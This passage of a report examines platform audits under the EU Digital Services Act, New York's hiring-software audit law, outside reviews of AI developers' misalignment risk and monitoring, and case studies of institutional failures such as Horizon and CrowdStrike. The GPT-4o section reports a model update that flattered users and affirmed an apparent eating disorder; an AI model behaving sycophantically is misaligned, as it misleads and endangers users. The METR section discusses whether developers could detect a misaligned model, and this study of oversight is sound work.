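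## What official and commissioned audits have concluded

The DSA obliges a very large platform to give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions, whereas academic researchers have to apply for its internal data. New York City has a separate audit law for hiring software, and two leading AI developers have agreed to let in outside reviewers. In all three settings, organisations usually have a say in who examines them.

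### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to pay for their own yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the third chapter of the law, which range from publishing a contact address to assessing systemic risks, and any commitments it has made under official codes of conduct. FTI Consulting (2024) audited X from mid-March to 26 August 2024, covering the 12 months up to 23 August.

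Platforms choose their auditors, within limits. An audit firm must not have advised the platform on the matters being audited in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets out the conclusions auditors can reach on each of a platform's duties. "Positive" means the platform complied, and "positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor recommends improvements. "Negative" means it did not comply, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors can decline to reach a conclusion if they lack the evidence to decide.

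Auditors must base each conclusion on a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from accounting, where the alternative is limited assurance. According to Ciferi's guide to sustainability audits, auditors who give reasonable assurance gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then state that the company complied. With limited assurance, they do less work and typically state only that they found no sign of a problem. The European Commission chose the stricter standard to make the audits more rigorous.

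Reasonable assurance has no fixed confidence level, unlike the 3/*n* rule, which uses 95%. Auditors traditionally multiply three risks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a platform sends some legally required notices late, a 40% chance that its internal checks miss this, and a 25% chance that the auditor's sample misses it too. The chance that notices are late and nobody catches it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. Nobody can put comparable figures on the chance that a feed damages public debate, so auditors rely mostly on judgement when they give assurance about systemic risks.

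The audit also covers less than the word suggests. In the audit report that X (2025) published, the accountancy firm BDO describes its task as evaluating the systems and processes X uses to meet its duties. X is responsible for determining which duties apply. A platform can have an orderly process for assessing a risk and still misjudge it badly.

### Where auditors find fault

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the 2025 round. Of the conclusions on individual duties, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. A year earlier, the figures were 72%, 17% and 11%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms itself, and the second round included services that the first did not.

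Even so, 19 of the 23 overall opinions were negative. This is what one would expect when a single failure decides the result. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each of 50 duties, independently of the others, it would fail at least one of them 95% of the time. The overall opinion therefore reveals little about a platform, and the conclusions on separate duties are more useful:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
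|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks every year (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against them (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep the documents behind the assessment (Article 34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Promptly tell people what it decided about content they reported (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Platforms most often failed audits on their duty to respond to people who report posts. Auditors can check this easily by sampling reports and seeing whether each person got an answer, how long it took, and whether it explained how to challenge the decision. Assessments of risks to elections or public health are harder to audit because there is no agreed standard for what makes them adequate.

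Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audit reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process. For example, platforms must assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it, and the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when to do this. The auditors would have needed their own view of how much risk is too much to say that a particular feature should have been assessed. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some of the benchmarks came from the platforms.

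The conclusions on recommender systems have the same limit. Platforms must describe the main factors that determine what users see and give users ways to influence them. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on these duties in 2025, although many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight the factors. A platform could describe every factor correctly without knowing what its feed shows a teenager who has watched a few videos about dieting.

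Regulators' findings are a partly independent check on the auditors. In 2025, Stripchat, a site for sexual webcam shows, was the only platform to receive a fully positive audit opinion. In March 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). If the Commission confirms this, Stripchat's auditor may have passed a platform that was failing to meet a central duty, although the Commission may have examined a different period or applied a stricter standard.

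### No conclusion during an investigation

Many auditors decline to judge whether a platform has met a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. The industry group for EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends this in many cases, on the grounds that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

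The practice continued in the 2026 round, some of which is still unpublished. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's measures to protect minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content. Regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating all three. Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of the online shop Shein, including some related to how Shein explains its recommender system and lets users adjust it. In February, the Commission had opened proceedings against Shein over addictive design, illegal products and the transparency of that system (European Commission, *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

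Auditors rarely have all the evidence, so missing some of it is a weak reason to reach no conclusion. Deloitte could have limited its conclusion to the evidence it had seen. Declining to reach a conclusion also makes the published results look better, because the missing conclusions concern duties that a regulator already suspects a platform of breaching. KPMG's percentages for Article 34(1) correspond to one negative conclusion and four missing ones among 22 platforms. If all four had been negative, the failure rate would have been 23% instead of 5%. KPMG's headline figures of 79%, 15% and 6% add up to 100% because they exclude the missing conclusions.

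The auditors did not overlook a fault in these cases, so the cases support claim A only indirectly. But users, journalists and smaller regulators who rely on the audits learn nothing about the duties that matter most.

Comparing a platform's risk assessments from year to year has also become harder. Scott and Jahangir report that Meta merged its assessments of Facebook and Instagram into one document with 45% fewer pages and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Shein, Pornhub and XVideos changed their scoring too. If a risk falls from "high" to "medium" in such a year, the service may have become safer, or the new scoring may explain the drop. Platforms could avoid this problem by scoring risks with both methods in the first year after a change.

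### Auditors who do find against their clients

FTI did not follow the industry group's advice. In 2024, it was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk, at a time when the Commission was investigating X on the same subject. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affect systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data but could not produce it. FTI also found that X leaves borderline posts online but limits their reach, and that it treated this policy only as a safeguard, although the policy could also create risks.

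X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and the unclear law. For the next audit, it hired BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, BDO reached no negative conclusions on X's other duties but gave a negative overall opinion because of the many open investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same situation and gave no overall opinion.

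Albert takes X's change of auditor as a sign that platforms can replace a critical auditor with a more deferential one. X's motive is unknown, and changing auditors can be healthy, since some EU audit rules require it. AliExpress also changed auditors after the first round, in which KPMG had given no conclusion on how the platform handled systemic risk. By 2026 its auditor was FTI. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low", but FTI concluded that the company "has not demonstrated that its mitigation measures were sufficiently effective" against illegal, unsafe and apparently counterfeit products.

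FTI also found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected this argument. FTI first reached a negative conclusion before the Commission issued its preliminary findings against Pornhub in March 2026, which shows that a commercial auditor can be critical without waiting for the regulator.

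The European Commission announced its final decision against AliExpress in July 2026 (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), one of the faults was that traders could avoid product checks by listing goods in a category with looser rules, and AliExpress had too few staff to stop them. These breaches lasted until at least June 2025, well after the first audit.

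The DSA's independence rules cover an auditor's fees, length of service and other business with the platform. They don't prevent a platform from preferring auditors who tend not to reach conclusions. If a regulator assigned the auditors and platforms still paid them, a firm would have less reason to worry about losing a client. But three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so their shared habits would remain.

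### TikTok's rabbit holes

TikTok's main feed recommends more of whatever a user engages with, so someone who keeps watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image can end up with an endless series of them. The European Commission calls this a rabbit hole. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, it preliminarily concluded that TikTok had neither adequately assessed this effect nor taken adequate measures against it.

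In the "Concentrated Content" section of its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok accepts that repeatedly seeing similar videos can harm people even if each video complies with its rules. It uses software to break up series of such videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok judged whether this works. TikTok gave a single rating to a category of risks from online engagement and lowered it from medium-high to medium to account for its safeguards. Its evidence included the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges.

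TikTok's control loop for this risk measured those removals, which don't show whether the software that breaks up series of similar videos works. That software acts on videos that TikTok allows. TikTok could remove every video that breaks its rules and still show someone 50 permitted videos about losing weight. Isola also found little information on how often users get similar videos after watching a first one, or whether the videos become more extreme.

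TikTok could run a better test by picking users who have watched two dieting videos to the end and applying a stronger version of the software to a random half of them. It could then count how many of each group's next 100 recommendations are about dieting. The DSA's auditors could ask for the result.

The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* gives more detail on the Commission's reasoning. Users can tap a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives more weight to how long they watch. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop basing recommendations on viewing time, rely more on what users ask for, and test the algorithm regularly. A researcher with test accounts might notice that the button has little effect but would struggle to find out why.

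The European Commission can demand internal documents, inspect premises, require explanations of algorithms and fine companies for misleading answers. For its February 2026 preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design, it used the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and replies to many requests for information. It also reviewed research and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction.

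TikTok's auditor was entitled to much of the same information as the Commission but reached no conclusion on TikTok's handling of systemic risk in the first round. The main difference is probably the mandate. The Commission could choose a specific harm and trace it from the algorithm's design to the safeguards, while the auditor had a year to check dozens of duties for a client. Other enforcement cases also depend on the content of risk assessments. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) notes that the Commission faulted the online shop Temu for relying on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service.

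The finding about TikTok is preliminary. TikTok can reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. A confirmed finding would establish that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk, but not how many users the feed has harmed.

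The law firm Slaughter and May argues that companies should be able to know with reasonable certainty how to comply, but that Articles 34 and 35 never mention addictive design and regulators have offered little guidance on it. This is a fair objection to penalties but a less convincing defence of TikTok's risk assessment, because TikTok had itself identified the risk of repeated videos and needed no guidance to see that removals do not measure it.

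ChatGPT will come under the same system in January 2027. The first 19 services had about a year from the start of their duties to produce an audit, so ChatGPT's first report may not be due until early 2028.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

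The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and continue to use the tool. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. Like the demographic parity gap, the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks the right people, so a tool that chose at random would get nearly perfect ratios.

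Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that lets a manager make the final choice can argue that its tool falls outside the law. When a website has no audit, a visitor can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one outside the law's scope, or is ignoring the law.

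The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department.

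Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because rejected candidates usually don't know that software scored them. The department's own reviews also missed problems. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one. Because these were only potential violations, the department's true miss rate is unknown, but its single finding was clearly not a reliable measure of compliance.

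### Outside reviewers at AI developers

AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their internal safety evidence. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

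METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and efforts to train models to behave well. It judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters more than the agreement itself, because it affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because safeguards work, a developer can hope to keep it low by maintaining them. If it is low only because models can't yet do enough damage, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve, and each substantially more capable model would need the same review again. In that case, the absence of harm does not show that the developer controls its system.

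METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a practical argument for giving reviewers inside access. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

Both companies have since announced longer-lasting arrangements, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

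| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Embedded in the company, within a scope agreed with each reviewer |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Reviewers publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

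Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has more organisations examining its systems, so another reviewer is more likely to catch what one misses, but each may have only a partial view. Agreeing the scope in advance also limits an audit, since the most serious fault may lie outside it.

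The comparison with bank examiners is useful, but METR has less power. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't send them away. METR can publish its concerns but can't stop a developer from releasing a model. A right to publish that the company can't veto still matters a great deal, because a company that could suppress critical reports would leave the public with only the favourable ones. Redactions are harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or the main evidence for a problem.

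### Questions the audits left open

All of these examinations concern how a system behaves or how an organisation manages it. None tested whether the organisation could replace the system or do without it, so they are relevant to claim A but hardly at all to claim B.

| Type of audit | Question it answered | Question about control it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly DSA audit | Did the platform meet its legal duties, apart from those on which the auditor gave no conclusion? | Would the platform notice and correct harm that its feed causes? |
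| Commission investigation of TikTok | Did TikTok adequately assess and reduce the risk of harmful repetition? The preliminary answer is no. | Would the proposed changes let users steer their own feeds? |
| New York bias audit | How often did a hiring tool select people of each sex, race and ethnicity? | Can the employer tell whether the tool picks suitable people, and hire without it? |
| State Comptroller's audit | Did the city enforce its hiring law effectively? | How many employers use such tools without an audit? |
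| METR's review of Anthropic | Was it plausible that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026? | Would Anthropic detect and contain a misaligned model that was capable of such harm? |

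## Case reports: institutions that could not see or correct what their systems did

Auditors can rarely test whether an organisation would notice and correct a serious fault in its own system. Past failures offer some evidence, because inquiries, regulators and the companies themselves have reconstructed what went wrong. These accounts cover disasters, and hardly ever faults that someone caught before they did harm. They can therefore show how institutions miss faults, but not how often this happens.

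| System | Who relied on it | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software | The Post Office and the courts | Ten years from the first press reports to the judgment against it |
| Dutch risk model for childcare benefits | Tax officials | More than six years from the date when the tax office should have deleted data on dual nationality |
| Trading algorithms in the Flash Crash | Investors across American markets | Minutes to stop, almost five months to explain |
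| Facebook's ranking of posts | Facebook's users | About five months after engineers noticed |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | ChatGPT's users | Five days |
| CrowdStrike's security software | Organisations running Windows computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty file, ten days to get nearly all computers back |

### Horizon

From 1999, the British Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, software from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, who had to make up any money missing from the till. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded payment anyway, and prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

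*Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. About 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what they had suffered.

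Subpostmasters could see the figures for their own branch but not the records of known errors. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes. Some also knew of bugs in the version that replaced it in 2010. Fujitsu's staff knew about bugs too. Yet for as long as the original version was in use, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

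The law made it hard for defendants to challenge the Post Office's computer records. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. This rule was a burden in the many cases where nobody doubted the record, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

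Even a very reliable system can produce false accusations on this scale. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, and that one balance in 10,000 shows a serious shortfall that isn't real. The software is right 99.99% of the time, but it produces 52 false shortfalls a year. Actual convictions averaged about 60 a year. If another 52 shortfalls a year were real, half of the subpostmasters with a serious shortfall would have done nothing wrong. A court therefore needs to know what share of reported shortfalls come from bugs, and it can't work that out from the system's overall accuracy alone.

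The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2015, the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the independent firm investigating its Horizon software. The Post Office then spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving in court that the software was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. More than 500 of them sued as a group, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Post Office paid the group £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning most of the subpostmasters' remaining convictions.

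The inquiry has not yet published its findings on who was responsible. In July 2026, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that five more volumes would appear together and that the work would take some more months. He had begun sending warning letters to the people and institutions he expects to criticise, who have a right to respond first. At the end of November, the police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

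Horizon was ordinary software, so engineers could trace its bugs. A clear account of how a particular bug had caused a particular shortfall could have saved a defendant. But better tools for explaining software would not have been enough, because people at the Post Office and Fujitsu already knew that Horizon made mistakes, and defendants did not benefit from that knowledge. The Post Office could have prevented most of the harm if it had stopped prosecuting people on Horizon's evidence alone, even with the system still running.

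### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office ran a system much like the imaginary benefits agency's. The office paid childcare benefit to about 583,000 households, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, which took nationality as one of its inputs and scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning that it could change how it worked in response to experience without a programmer specifying the change.

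Officials examined the applications with high scores. When parents asked to change a benefit they already received, the tax office kept paying the old amount until an official had made a decision, and then paid the amount the official had decided on, according to an official review published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024). In these cases, a high score did not change the payment by itself. But Amnesty International found that the officials got no information on why the model had given an application a high score.

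The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Politico's account in the AI Incident Database describes a student with three children under six who received a bill for over €100,000. She assumed it was a mistake, but the ordeal lasted nine years.

These bills were so large partly because of how the tax office interpreted the law. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the benefit for the whole year. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. In Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the head of the data protection authority calls the court's rulings against parents unprecedented in their seriousness.

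The rulings also removed an important source of feedback. Parents kept losing their appeals, so the tax office could take the rulings as confirmation that it was right. Appeals can reveal an agency's errors only if the court checks the decision against something other than the agency's own assumptions.

The Dutch tax office should have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held such data on some 1.4 million people, according to the data protection authority's statement *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*. A year later, two Dutch news organisations reported that the authority was examining whether the tax office had used nationality to choose whom to investigate (Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019)). In July 2020, the authority concluded that the use of nationality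 in the tax office's model was unlawful and discriminatory. That month, the tax office's managers shut the model down because it did not meet the requirements of the GDPR. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million that November.

Giving officials the reasons for each score might have exposed the use of nationality sooner. It might also have changed very little, because the tax office openly treated dual nationality as a risk factor. An official who learned that nationality had raised a score could have taken this as a good reason to investigate, and that decision would have been discriminatory even though the explanation was accurate. An explanation also would not have reduced a bill that the courts considered lawful.

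The model cannot have caused the whole scandal, because the tax office had been stopping families' benefits since 2004, nine years before it had the model. In 2024, a parliamentary inquiry blamed the state much more broadly, and its members described those in power as "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people’s rights" (Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)).

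Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, argue that harm of this kind emerges from the interaction of agencies, laws, officials and software, so nobody can find it by examining an algorithm alone. They studied the wider Dutch social security system, where agencies automatically exchange data about claimants. These agencies have to serve citizens while policing them for fraud, and treat people as individuals while standardising decisions to save money. Politicians shift their emphasis between these aims. Segeren and colleagues think the focus on efficiency and fraud in the early 2010s was instrumental in the scandal, and that the focus on efficiency is now returning because of AI and staff shortages.

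The government has since made the data protection authority responsible for coordinating oversight of algorithms, but the new role had no formal powers at the time of the study. In its annual report for 2023, the authority found that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

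### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down over 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly (SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*). The algorithms involved mostly followed rules that people had written, and at least the one at the centre of the official explanation worked as instructed.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that explanation at length. At 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The firm's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

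High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose that 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders buy these and quickly resell them to one another, volume might rise to 60,000. The algorithm would then sell 5,400, although nobody new wants to own them, because its control loop measures volume instead of demand.

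It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms that normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days studied, so they could not absorb a sale of this size. The most active of these firms, the high-frequency traders, kept trading in the same pattern as on the previous three days.

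The fall spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause gave traders time to enter new buy orders, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

Regulators took much longer to find out what had happened. They collected data on more than 19 billion shares and on the best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). They published a preliminary report after 12 days but still had no explanation, as Euromoney's *Markets* points out. They completed the final report on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Chilton, one of the regulators' commissioners, concludes in the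 statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, which the official explanation had left out. Experts disagree about details of the big sale. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a data company's claim that none of the seller's orders were for immediate execution, and a study that found half of them were.

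A better explanation of any one algorithm would not have revealed the danger, because anyone at the investment firm could have understood the 9% rule completely without knowing how hundreds of other firms would respond to it. Demetis (2017), in *The systemic role of technology in the creation of financial instability*, argues more generally that each algorithm controls its own actions, but their combined effect emerges from interactions that regulators cannot see. The exchange did not need an explanation to stop the fall, because it only had to detect an extreme price movement and pause trading.

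### Facebook's ranking fault

Facebook deletes posts that break its rules and moves some permitted posts lower in people's feeds, where fewer people see them. These include posts from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught spreading misinformation. In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of such posts. The feed was distributing them more widely instead of moving them down, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

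The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. The public learned of the bug from a leaked internal report, described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The Verge put the duration at six months, but its dates span closer to five. The bug had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

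The extent of the harm the fault caused is disputed. According to the internal report, as many as half of all views of the feed were exposed to potential risks. This does not mean half of the posts people saw were harmful. If 1 in 100 views had been of posts by the misinformation accounts, a 30% increase would raise that share to 1.3 in 100. The fault also affected Russian state media and posts that probably contained nudity or violence. Meta, Facebook's owner, confirmed that it had found inconsistencies on five occasions, but called the increases small and temporary. It later complained that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug (TechHQ).

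Oversight worked in part, because Facebook's monitoring detected the surge. But for five months its engineers could not trace the surge to its cause, although they had all the access that outside auditors ask for. Such access therefore does not guarantee a quick diagnosis.

Users had far less chance of noticing the fault. Even if Facebook had truthfully explained why each post appeared, for instance because a friend had shared it, the explanation would have been the same with or without the fault. The fault changed how far posts spread, which only Facebook could measure. Researchers who studied the feed during those months would have measured a ranking that Facebook did not intend, and they could not have known it.

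### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The updated model was much more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. It praised people's ideas, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder, ChatGPT gave affirmations that celebrated hunger (*The User Is Always… a Genius!*).

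OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which raise or lower an answer's score and so shape what the model learns. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

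OpenAI then tested the combined model in several ways:

- Its standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of its expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI decided to trust the figures over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly poor check because people tend to like flattery, so the fault could improve the ratings OpenAI was using to look for faults. A larger trial with the same ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident. The case is a small, real example of the problem Christiano describes, in which a system gets better at a measurable target while the thing people care about gets worse.

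By Sunday, 27 April, user complaints and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company published a fuller account on 2 May but still described parts of it as an early assessment.

The complexity of learned models matters more in this case than in the others. Nobody could tell from the new model's weights that it would flatter people, and OpenAI could not predict the effect of combining the changes. Yet OpenAI corrected the fault within days, before it fully understood the cause, because the symptoms were obvious and the old version was still available. A less noticeable change could have lasted much longer. For example, if the update had made the model slightly more likely to recommend one kind of loan, individual users would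 have had no reason to complain.

Explaining each answer better would not have reliably fixed the problem either. A user who wanted reassurance might have been just as happy with a flattering answer and a plausible reason for it. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy and take its testers' doubts seriously. It has promised to do both, and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### The CrowdStrike outage

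On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*). Organisations around the world relied on the same software to detect cyberattacks, so their computers failed at the same time. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024), published a day later. By then the company understood how the crash had happened.

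CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between a new template for recognising attacks, introduced in February, and the program that used it. The template had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, because the program did not need to read a twenty-first value. The update of 19 July required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read past the end of its list, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

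The fault in CrowdStrike's software had been there for five months and had passed several rounds of tests. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field, so none included the condition that set off the fault, and repeating them would not have revealed it. Another program checked new files before release, but its check was based on the wrong assumption that there would be 21 values.

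The crashes, however, were obvious, and nobody had to prove them in court. Each crashed computer left a record that pointed to the faulty program, and CrowdStrike's engineers could reproduce the error. The learned models in CrowdStrike's software were not involved, so the engineers did not have to work out what a model had learned.

Even with the explanation, technicians had to repair many computers by hand because the machines kept crashing on restart and could not reliably download the corrected file. CrowdStrike had more than 97% of its customers' Windows installations back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, close to the normal level (CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024)). How well a hospital or an airline coped in the meantime depended on whether its staff could work without those computers.

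CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over when they install them. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the 8 million computers and then stopped, it would have crashed 80,000 of them. Staged releases work well for faults that appear immediately, but are much less useful when the harm takes years to discover, as it did with Horizon.

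### Organisational and technical opacity

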